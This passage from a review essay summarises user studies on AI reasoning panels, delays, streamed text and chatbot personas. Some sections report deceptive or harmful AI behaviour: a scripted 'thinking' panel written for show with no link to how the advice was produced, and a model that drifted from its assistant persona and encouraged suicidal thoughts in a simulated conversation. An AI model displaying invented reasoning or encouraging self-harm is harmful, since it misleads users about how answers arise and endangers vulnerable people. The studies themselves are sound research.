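| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

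The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since each person saw as many wrong answers as right ones, these figures provide a second way to work out how many wrong answers people accepted:

Share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With the full trace, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so people accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. With the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so they accepted about 53%. These percentages differ from those in the table by a point or so, perhaps because the two sets of figures leave out different responses. By either method, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and at most two points more of the wrong ones.

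Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. If traces had only persuaded people, acceptance should have risen by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, to about 75% and 69% respectively, but acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. They also state that traces increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no reasoning. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but every group had that limitation.

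The study doesn't prove that traces inform people either. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, four from each person. If the judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±13 points for the increase in acceptance of right answers and ±14 points for the change in acceptance of wrong ones. The real margins are probably wider, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. The trace may have raised acceptance of wrong answers by several points without the study detecting it. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

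They also describe the arguments for and against as the only version that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gap between right and wrong answers was just as large with the full trace. People who saw the two-sided version were more cautious than those who saw the trace, accepting 57.3% of all answers compared with 64.5%. People who saw no explanation also accepted 57.3%. Caution is useful when a wrong answer could do harm, as with advice about ibuprofen, though the difference between 46.9% and 54.0% is also within the margin of error.

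It is unclear why arguing both sides would help someone who can't solve the problem. In the one example the paper prints, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer consists mostly of possible mistakes, such as a sign error in one step. Perhaps readers can tell a list of hypothetical mistakes from a real objection even if they can't do the calculation.

The summary group saw the version closest to what leading products show. Its members accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

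Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves. On problems they said they couldn't solve, 58.9% of judgments were right with the full trace, 56.7% with both sides of the argument and 46.7% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could solve, the group that saw only the answer did best, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% for the trace group. A long trace may help people who can't solve a problem and confuse people who can, but these subgroups are too small to tell.

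Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, and 35.6% of the rest. Palod and colleagues infer that the more convincing an explanation is, the worse people become at catching errors. But people gave this rating after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided the answer was right may have been more likely to call the trace helpful.

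### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A larger experiment provides better evidence that reasoning persuades people. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. For each candidate, participants guessed from scores on a résumé whether the person had got the job, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. One group saw a brief version of the model's reasoning and another saw a longer version with three lines of argument, both streamed word by word. A third group saw a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" instead of the reasoning.

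For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same information, and the AI was the better judge. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted for more than any other score. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score. With it, participants could do better than the AI.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra information | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
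|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the reasoning made people about four points more likely to agree with the AI in the cases where they had the best grounds to overrule it. The effect is small but statistically clear, unlike the differences in Palod and colleagues' study. The length of the reasoning made no noticeable difference. A user with kidney trouble is in a similar position if she asks about ibuprofen and the chatbot has no record of her condition. She may read a sensible discussion of dosage and give too little weight to her kidney trouble, which the discussion leaves out.

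The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than it looks in the last column. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people modestly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good policy, so they had less left to gain from the personality score.

Chen and colleagues refer to agreement as trust, but they didn't ask participants in each group how much they trusted the AI after seeing its advice, or what they thought the reasoning was. A participant could change her mind because the text made a good point about a candidate's experience, without forming any view of the model. The experiment measured agreement and accuracy, so it cannot show that a belief about the AI's inner workings caused either.

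### A panel that played no part in the answer

The reasoning shown in those experiments was at least about the problem. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested a panel whose text had nothing to do with how the chatbot produced its advice. They had 234 US adults describe two problems to a chatbot, a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them.

GPT-4o wrote a sentence or two of "thinking" for each message, following the researchers' instructions to state the chatbot's values and intentions. In these statements, the chatbot promised one group empathy and a lack of judgment, and another group reliable knowledge and expert guidance. The statements appeared in a panel for five seconds before the advice. A third group saw no panel. GPT-4o wrote everyone's advice from the same prompt, so the promises could not have influenced the advice.

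| Average rating of the chatbot | No panel | Emotional panel | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Compared with no panel, the emotional panel significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness, empathy and warmth. The expert panel significantly raised only the rating for understanding and trust. That rating combines statements such as "I trusted the chatbot" with statements about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals.

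Cox and colleagues also write that visible thinking shaped how competent the chatbot seemed, but competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Their claim depends on participants' written comments, as does the evidence about effort, which participants did not rate on a scale. One participant shown the expert panel felt that the chatbot "was working for me to solve my problem", while one who saw no panel thought it had "put minimal effort into its response".

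The group without a panel apparently didn't have to wait five seconds either, so the pause may account for some of these differences. But both panels stayed up for the same time, and the emotional one still scored ten points higher on emotional responsiveness, so the words also had an effect.

Some participants found the emotional panel patronising or fake. Others expected detailed, personal advice after reading such a promising panel, but received a generic sentence or two. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

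Commercial panels usually draw on a real trace, but a user couldn't easily tell if one didn't. A sentence like "I aim to give evidence-based guidance" looks the same whether it summarizes a real trace or comes from a separate instruction to sound like an expert.

### Noticing flaws in the steps

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice that something is wrong when they can read an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture, a description of a situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, along with the reasoning behind it. The reasoning was sound in some cases, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

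Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound explanations, so some of the apparent successes were probably due to luck or general suspicion.

Missing steps are the most common flaw and the one most relevant to a panel that shows only a summary. When Park and colleagues had another model check explanations from six AI models, it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of them.

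Participants also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the AI to make similar judgments. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82. Park and colleagues conclude that people often equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. But flaws did matter to people who noticed them. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.2 after sound reasoning and 2.3 after reasoning with a contradiction. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, trust averaged 2.0 for those who reported an error and 3.1 for those who didn't.

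These averages don't show which came first. People who like the verdict may read the reasoning less carefully, but finding a contradiction may also make them like the verdict less.

The researchers varied tone separately by swapping a few words, using ones such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones. Participants reported fewer errors when the wording was more confident (in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones), but their agreement and trust barely changed. These averages include sound explanations, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to call confident writing wrong rather than a failure to see a particular flaw.

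Everyone in this experiment saw some reasoning, so it can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better without any. Participants also had to answer a direct question about errors before giving their other ratings. A user reading a panel in a product gets no such prompt and might notice even less.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people recruited in university classes the same problems in six formats. These included a bare answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by a solution, and a list of smaller questions. GPT-5 produced all of them and reached the right answer each time, but the researchers then put a single error into some.

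More participants chose the plan as their favourite format (26%) than ordinary steps (22%), but they did better with ordinary steps. They found the planted error 95.5% of the time with ordinary steps and 57.1% of the time with the plan, and they wrongly reported an error in 7.7% and 19.2% of the sound versions, respectively. That false alarm rate was 20.8% with the list of smaller questions, which participants picked most often as the best format for critical evaluation.

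At most 50 people judged each format in this part of the study, and only some of them saw a correct version, so a handful of people may account for the difference in false alarm rates. The gap in finding errors is stronger evidence, and it suggests that asking users which panel they like best is a poor way to design one that helps them catch mistakes.

Lim and colleagues also asked participants to pick the step that led most directly to the answer. Agreement was low, ranging from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two users can therefore read the same reasoning and differ about which step led to the answer. Lim and colleagues also collected ratings of reliance and of how easy the reasoning was to understand, but did not ask what participants believed the model had done.

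### What people think they are reading

People can understand a trace without understanding the model that produced it. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tool that divides DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and displays them as expandable blocks or a timeline. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the labels and summaries. In the experiment, 18 people studied traces for three problems using both displays and the plain text.

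The displays made the traces easier to follow. Two researchers scored participants' descriptions of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, and the median was 1.5 with either display and 1 with the plain text. Participants also estimated how much of the reasoning consisted of checking. They were typically off by 14.6 percentage points with the plain text and by 0.3 with the displays. The small error with the displays is unsurprising because they showed the correct percentage.

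People were no better at judging whether the model's answer was right with the blocks or the timeline than with the plain text. With the plain text, 17 of the 18 were correct, compared with 17 for the blocks and 16 for the timeline. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. People's confidence and how logical they found the reasoning didn't differ much either.

Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace accurately represents the process inside the model. Yet their paper describes the displays as a way to reduce the "black box", and participants talked as though they were watching the model work. One said that it "did already solve the problem after the second phase", and another was surprised by how long it had spent checking its work. Both comments are fair descriptions of the text, but they might be right or wrong about the model, and the tidy, labelled phases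 give readers no reason to doubt them.

Letting people edit a model's reasoning could teach them more about what that reasoning does. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a study in which users could inspect and edit the reasoning before the model gave a final answer. They felt more in control, and all of them valued seeing the reasoning first. Feeling in control is a weak measure of what users learn, but editing a step lets them check whether the answer depends on it, which they can't do by only reading the reasoning.

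Palod and colleagues came closer to measuring a belief about the model. After each problem they asked, "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the full traces. The one-sided arguments got the highest share even though they couldn't show how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer, since DeepSeek V3 had written them afterward, knowing only the problem and the answer.

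Some participants had apparently mistaken a good justification for an account of what the model did. Others may have meant only that the text helped them follow the solution. The question doesn't distinguish between these two meanings, and it labels the text "AI reasoning" before participants can give their own opinion.

Cox and colleagues collected written comments that contain clearer cases. One participant "appreciated seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". Another, who saw the expert panel, said it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". Both were wrong about the product, since GPT-4o had written the panel on request and the advice came from a separate prompt. But the researchers assumed the chatbot was thinking when they asked how people felt while it was "thinking", and they didn't count how many people held such beliefs.

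Cox and colleagues measured one belief with a questionnaire at the end of the session, which asked whether chatbots have intelligence and feelings. The three groups' answers did not differ significantly, and the researchers used this result to confirm that the groups were comparable. Because the questions came after the conversations, the result is also weak evidence that the panels changed how this chatbot came across without changing what people believe about chatbots in general. Two short exchanges would be unlikely to change a settled view, but months of daily use might.

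None of these experiments asked people what they thought the panel was, whether a log of the computation, notes the model writes for itself, a summary by another model, or text produced for show. No other study that asks this has turned up, though one may well exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations leave users' private beliefs largely unobserved, so those records can't answer the question either.

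Researchers could easily run the missing experiment. They could show everyone the same summary, tell half of them that a second model wrote it, and ask an open question about where the text came from before offering any options. If the people told about the second model then judged the AI's honesty or dangers differently, the difference would probably be due to their beliefs about the panel.

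## Experiments and field data on waiting time and streaming text

Even when a chatbot has no reasoning panel, users may take the time it needs to start or finish an answer as a sign of how hard it worked. The scripted panels that Cox and colleagues tested came with a five-second pause, which may have had its own effect. Other researchers have varied the timing separately.

### What sets the pace

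Before the first word appears, the request may have to queue behind other people's, the model has to process the context, and many models then write hidden reasoning. After that, the answer usually appears about as fast as the model generates it. Roughly:

Wait for the first word = time in the queue + time to process the context + (hidden reasoning tokens ÷ tokens per second)

Time to write the answer = answer tokens ÷ tokens per second

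Suppose a model uses 1,200 tokens of hidden reasoning on the ibuprofen question and writes a 300-token answer. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives GPT-4o's average speed through OpenAI's service for developers as about 60 tokens per second. At that speed, the user would wait 20 seconds for the reasoning and another 5 seconds for the answer. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) gives about 133 tokens per second for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The waits would then be 9 seconds and just over 2 seconds. Smaller models tend to be faster because they do less arithmetic for each token.

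A user's wait can also depend on other people's requests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture site where visitors compare chatbots, in *Worth the Wait?*. Until October 2026, a server fault let one slow model delay every other visitor's request. The site also stored some answers and reused them when somebody asked the same question. Stored answers typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of prompts.

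Companies can also choose how fast text appears. The developers of compar:IA wrote code that released stored answers in pieces, with short pauses, "to mimic real streaming behavior". *Streaming, Fast and Slow* proposes slowing text to the user's reading speed, which would free computing power for other users.

A user who waits 20 seconds can't tell whether the model wrote 1,200 tokens of reasoning or her request sat in a queue. If a product usually starts answering within a second but takes a minute to start on a difficult problem, hidden reasoning is a likely explanation. But she can learn very little about how much reasoning the model did by comparing wait times between two products, or between a quiet morning and a busy evening.

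### Competence, deliberation or visible work

Researchers have made conflicting predictions about how people react to speed. compar:IA's designers expected fast answers to seem more fluent or reliable. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate. People apparently think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they take slowness as a sign of difficulty.

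Users might instead take a delay as a sign of deliberation. Kruger and colleagues found that people rate a poem or painting more highly when told it took longer to make, and people might judge a chatbot's answers the same way.

Buell and Norton (2011) proposed in *The Labor Illusion* that people give credit for work they can see. They built a mock travel website and had 266 people search for the same flights. Some got their results immediately. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds while watching a progress bar. In half of these waiting conditions, the site also showed a changing list of the airline sites being searched and the fares found so far. People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.4 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.0 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings with or without the list.

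In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one and said which they would choose. Both sites returned identical flights. When the slow site displayed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it displayed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it.

The amount of work the site did mattered less than whether people could watch it. In another experiment, the site searched either 3 or 36 other sites. People noticed the difference, but it didn't significantly affect how much they valued the service. Buell and Norton also showed some people a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. On average, these people guessed that the service had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search guessed 28. Yet those who saw the list and progress bar valued the service less.

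Buell and Norton propose that visible work makes people feel that the company has made an effort for them, and that they respond with gratitude. The evidence for this explanation is weaker because their measure of effort included questions about the website's expertise and thoroughness, and participants answered it just after rating the service. People who simply liked the site may have given it high marks for everything. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, later found that customers who could watch employees at work valued the service more and thought the employees tried harder, but that study involved real effort by people rather than a website.

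A chatbot's streamed answer is both the display of work and the result, whereas a travel site's list of searches is separate from the flights it finds. A reader may like streaming because it looks like work, or simply because text that arrives at a comfortable pace is easier to follow, which requires no belief about the machine.

### A pause before the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied only the wait before the first word. They had 240 US adults who regularly used AI assistants complete three writing tasks or three advice tasks with GPT-4o's help. Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds after every prompt. The model started generating at once and did no extra work during the longer waits; the researchers' software held back the text until the time was up, then released it at 25 tokens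 per second.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers an average of 5.8 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, while those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated them 6.1. People also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.4 and 6.2). The usefulness result is less certain because Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings. If delay affected none of them and the ratings were independent, at least one result that strong would still appear by chance nearly one time in five.

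The delay apparently made answers seem more thoughtful, but it made no significant difference to how much people trusted the assistant's information or how many prompts they sent.

Tan and colleagues also asked whether people had noticed a delay. About 27% said yes in the 2-second group, 66% in the 9-second group and 82% in the 20-second group. These 140 people then explained how the delay had influenced them, and some gave more than one kind of answer:

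- 45% said that it had made little or no difference.
- 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.
- 14% thought that something might be wrong with the system or the connection.
- 14% said that waiting was fine if the answer turned out to be good.

One participant assumed that the assistant needed time because it was providing a lot of information. This was wrong, because the software delayed every answer by the same amount, though it is a sensible theory of chatbots in general. Another participant said that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off". The question they were answering mentioned thoughtfulness as an example of a quality the delay might have affected, which may have encouraged some people to talk about thinking.

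Delay had the opposite effect in a spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people wear virtual reality headsets and talk to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The system took about 1.5 seconds to transcribe what the person said, generate a reply and turn it into speech. For some characters, the researchers added delays to bring the total to 4 or 6.5 seconds.

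When a character simply stood there during the wait, people found it less competent and less engaging after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. They also had a worse impression of it and felt more uncomfortable with it. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest as their least favourite.

In some conversations, Maslych and colleagues had the character touch its chin and say something like "Hmm, let's see" while the person waited. This made the longer delays seem shorter, but it did not significantly improve ratings of the character's competence or the overall impression. If people had taken the gesture for careful thought, we might expect them to have rated the character as more competent.

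Context probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. People usually answer each other within a second in conversation, so a silence of several seconds is awkward. A hotel receptionist's question about a booking also doesn't call for much thought, but someone waiting for a chatbot to evaluate a job offer may think a pause is appropriate. Product designers therefore can't assume that a delay will make an AI seem either thoughtful or slow-witted.

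### The same words, streamed or all at once

Zhou and colleagues studied the speed at which text appears. Their 297 participants imagined writing a story or a business document, pressed a button, and watched an AI's continuation appear. The researchers had prepared all the texts in advance and assigned them to display styles at random. Participants then rated what they had seen from −2 to 2.

| How the text appeared | Comfortable to read | Quality of the text | Seems human | Trustworthy |
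|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words per minute | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 600 words per minute | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 6,000 words per minute | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 600 words per minute, from the last letter to the first | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 600 words per minute, letters in random order | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The middle speed, slightly faster than most people read, scored highest for both comfort and quality. This suggests that people rated text higher when they could read it easily. The differences in quality were small, and trust did not differ significantly between the three ordinary speeds.

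Some comments were about the machine. One participant liked the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power to generate a response", which made the answer seem accurate. She apparently believed that slower text meant more computation, while knowing that this was false. Others said that the fast tool lacked depth or that the random one was more creative, although Zhou and colleagues had not matched any style to a particular kind of text.

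The effects were much larger on compar:IA, where visitors chose their own questions. Two anonymous models answer a visitor's prompt side by side. The visitor can then vote for one or call it a tie, and sees the models' names only afterwards.

compar:IA started storing answers in March 2026. When a visitor's opening prompt matched one that the same model had answered in the previous 48 hours, the software drew a random number. Depending on the result, it either had the model write a new answer, which the visitor watched as it streamed, or replayed a stored one. The developers had meant replays to look like streaming, but another fault in the server cut short the pauses between the pieces. Most replays therefore filled their side of the screen almost at once, usually while the other answer was still appearing.

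This accident gave Chen and colleagues a natural experiment. A simple comparison of all streamed and stored answers would have been misleading, because the software could replay only answers to questions that people had asked before. They compared answers from the same model to the same prompt, where chance decided which kind the visitor saw. To estimate the effect on votes, they used a model of this form:

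W = β × (R_left − R_right) + adjustments for the prompt, the pair of models and the week

W is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost. R is 1 for a replayed answer and 0 for a streamed one, so β is the change in an answer's chance of winning when the site replays it. The adjustment for the week matters because the site made replays more likely in April.

Across the 1,005 votes that weren't ties, β was −25.8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±9. Replays won 22% of the time against streamed answers. Visitors who saw replays were similar to those who saw new answers, as expected from a random draw. When both answers were replays, the left-hand one won 49% of the time, so screen position made no difference.

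Replayed and streamed answers to the same prompt could still differ in wording, so Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. The average text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. The descriptions that voters could attach to their votes were also more favorable when the text streamed.

| Effect of appearing at once (percentage points) | Same model and prompt | Identical text |
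|---|---|---|
| Won a decisive vote | −25.8 | −27.3 |
| Voter called it complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Voter called it superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Voter called it incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Comparing identical texts rules out wording as the cause, but most of this comparison was not randomized. Each text streamed when it was new and was replayed later, typically within an hour, to a different visitor and often beside a different rival. Only 44 of the texts appeared solely in conversations that were part of the random draw. The difference among these was similar, at 28.2 points, though with a wide margin of error. The two comparisons make up for each other's main weakness, and together they are strong evidence that the display changed people's votes.

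The 57% and 29% figures exclude ties, which were over a third of the votes in the conversations covered by the draw. When Chen and colleagues counted a tie as half a win, the penalty for a replay fell to 15.9 points. Most visitors also left without voting. The questions were unusual too, since ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the draw, and many were short, such as a request for the capital of France. People might react differently to an instant answer to a question about their medication.

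Part of the penalty came from the contrast between a finished answer and one still in progress. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of streamed answers that appeared beside another streamed answer. The rate for replays, which appeared instantly, was 3.0 points lower beside a streamed answer and still 1.4 points lower beside another replay, when neither answer was streaming. Reasoning panels don't explain the penalty, since replays also lost in pairs without a reasoning model.

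### Effort or easier reading

The main gap in the compar:IA data is that they do not show why the penalty occurred. Voters may have inferred that an instant answer took no effort. They may also have found a sudden block of text harder to follow, or skimmed it while the other answer held their attention. A replay simultaneously changed the speed, whether the text appeared gradually, and the time available for reading, so the votes do not distinguish between these explanations.

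The descriptions don't settle the matter. A visitor who called a replay "superficial" may have thought the system had answered without thinking, or she may have skimmed the replay and missed many of its points. Voters chose the optional descriptions along with their vote, so even for "incorrect", which sounds like a judgment of fact, some may have picked a winner first and then looked for a reason to justify it.

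The penalty appeared to be larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), but the estimate for short answers is very uncertain. Both explanations would predict this pattern, because a long block is harder to read and also more surprising if it takes no time to write.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether gradually displayed answers have an advantage because readers infer more effort or because the text is easier to read. Everyone would see the same answer over the same length of time, but some people would see it appear at a readable pace, while others would see most of it appear in a burst at the end. The researchers would also tell half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If this weakened the advantage of the gradual version while people found it just as easy to read, inferred effort would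 be the better explanation. If the advantage stayed the same, easier reading would be the better explanation. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking how likely a specific claim in the answer is to be true before asking for an overall opinion, to show whether the display changes beliefs about accuracy.

### When the servers are busy

If people credit a chatbot for taking its time, answers that stream more slowly should win more votes. Chen and colleagues tested this in 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new. Slow answers also tend to be long or to come from reasoning models, so the researchers first calculated how long each answer should have taken given its model, its length and the amount of reasoning text. They then used the delays that other visitors experienced with the same model on the same day to isolate the part of the wait caused by congestion at the provider,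 which slows an answer without improving it.

Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4 points in the chance of winning. This fits Buell and Norton's finding that visible work raised ratings while longer waits did not.

The compar:IA votes are consistent with the finding that a 9-second pause made answers seem more thoughtful. compar:IA displays neither answer until both models have started, so a long pause by one model delays both, and the visitor can't tell which model caused it. The votes therefore mostly show whether people prefer answers that stream slowly, and provide little evidence about the effect of a pause before the first word.

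Longer waits made visitors less likely to continue. About 23% asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, visitors typically waited almost two minutes.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a conversation dataset that O'Brien and colleagues also used. They compared replies from different models in the same hour, so the time of day could not explain the result. Replies slowed by congestion made users less likely to send another message, but mainly with the older GPT-3.5 models and later in a conversation. For GPT-4 and newer models, the estimate was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

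These results depend on congestion affecting users only through the wait. That is not quite true of compar:IA, where a blocked server could also slow the rest of the site, and answers contained somewhat less reasoning text on busy days. Also, a user who stops asking questions may have become impatient or got what she needed.

### Beliefs behind the ratings

Most of these measures concern the answer or the experience of using the product. Tan and colleagues asked whether the responses were thoughtful and took account of the task's nuances. A person could agree without believing that the AI had thought about the task. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the AI's way of interacting seemed human. People can say yes because the text looks as if somebody is typing it, even if they don't believe the AI is human.

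The best direct evidence that users hold a theory about the machine comes from Tan and colleagues' study, in which 43 people (18% of all participants) took the delay as thinking or processing. This category combines two different ideas, because "processing" fairly describes what a computer does during most delays, while "thinking" may imply a mind. The 43 people also gave their explanation only after a question had drawn attention to the delay.

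Some compar:IA voters may have correctly guessed that the instant answers were stored. An answer that appears in a fraction of a second looks prewritten, and in the Searchlight survey about one in five Americans thought that all chatbot answers are. A voter who concluded that a stored answer must be worse would have been wrong, because the same model had written it for the same prompt. The site didn't ask voters how they thought either answer had been produced, so the number who reasoned this way is unknown.

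## Experiments on personas and humanlike presentation

Streaming text can look as if someone is typing, and a persona gives the apparent typist a name and a manner. Researchers have tested how much the persona affects the mind people attribute to a chatbot, and whether it affects their trust.

### How a character is made

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that training after pretraining teaches a model to play a particular character, a helpful and harmless "AI Assistant". Developers use example conversations and human preferences, and may also use a written description of how it should behave.

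If many of the example conversations pair a user's question about a medicine with a reply that starts, "I'd check with your pharmacist first," training makes such replies, including the word "I", more probable after such questions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a broader hypothesis from Marks and colleagues, which they call the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and that later training selects one of them and refines it.

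A company can change a model's character with standing instructions. It might tell the model to be Alex, a cheerful pharmacy helper, on one site and to answer briefly without a name on another. A person who tried both might conclude that one AI was kinder, though the same weights produced both sets of answers. Retraining the model to be warmer, by contrast, does change the weights.

A persona can affect more than tone. Lu and colleagues had three open models answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and also as themselves. They averaged each model's internal activity in each role and used the averages to define a direction:

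Assistant Axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average activity in the other roles

Personas such as consultants and reviewers lay near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts lay near the other. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant's end, it more readily claimed to be someone else. Some conversations had a similar effect without the researchers' intervention. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the Assistant's end, but emotional confessions and demands that a model reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

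Pressing a chatbot to drop the act and reveal what it really is may itself destabilize the character, so a strange answer is poor evidence of a hidden self. An assigned character also doesn't entirely replace the Assistant, at least in the small model Gemma 3 4B, where *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that the two share internal features.

### Machine, tool or companion

Many people hear chatbots described before they use one. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such descriptions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The "machine" video explained how an LLM generates text, the "tool" video explained what it is useful for, and the "companion" video described it as a potential social partner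 with intentions. All three lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

Participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three categories based on which ratings were correlated.

| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
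| Emotional capacities, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Humanlike overall | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised every rating except the physiological one by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't only repeating what they had heard. The effect appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

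The "emotional" category also includes having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will, which matter more than feelings to someone who fears a scheming AI. But even after the companion video, the average rating in this category was close to the bottom of the scale. The video seems to have made people a little less sure that LLMs lack these capacities, without convincing many that LLMs have them.

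The machine and tool videos did not detectably change how much mind people attributed to LLMs. Trust in LLMs' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.8 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.3. People who had watched any video were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities than people who had watched none, so a short explanation can apparently make people more confident in a belief without changing it.

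### Changing the chatbot itself

Other experiments vary the chatbot's own behaviour. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects. For some, the chatbot had a name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, used informal language and varied its reply speed. Others saw a robot emoji and got steady, neutral replies. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was warm and asked friendly questions or kept to the facts. They told everyone it was an AI.

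Each set of cues alone raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, and both together raised them by about 0.4. Ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. These results may not hold in other settings, since Lin cites user studies in which humanlike cues changed people's judgments of accuracy and risk.

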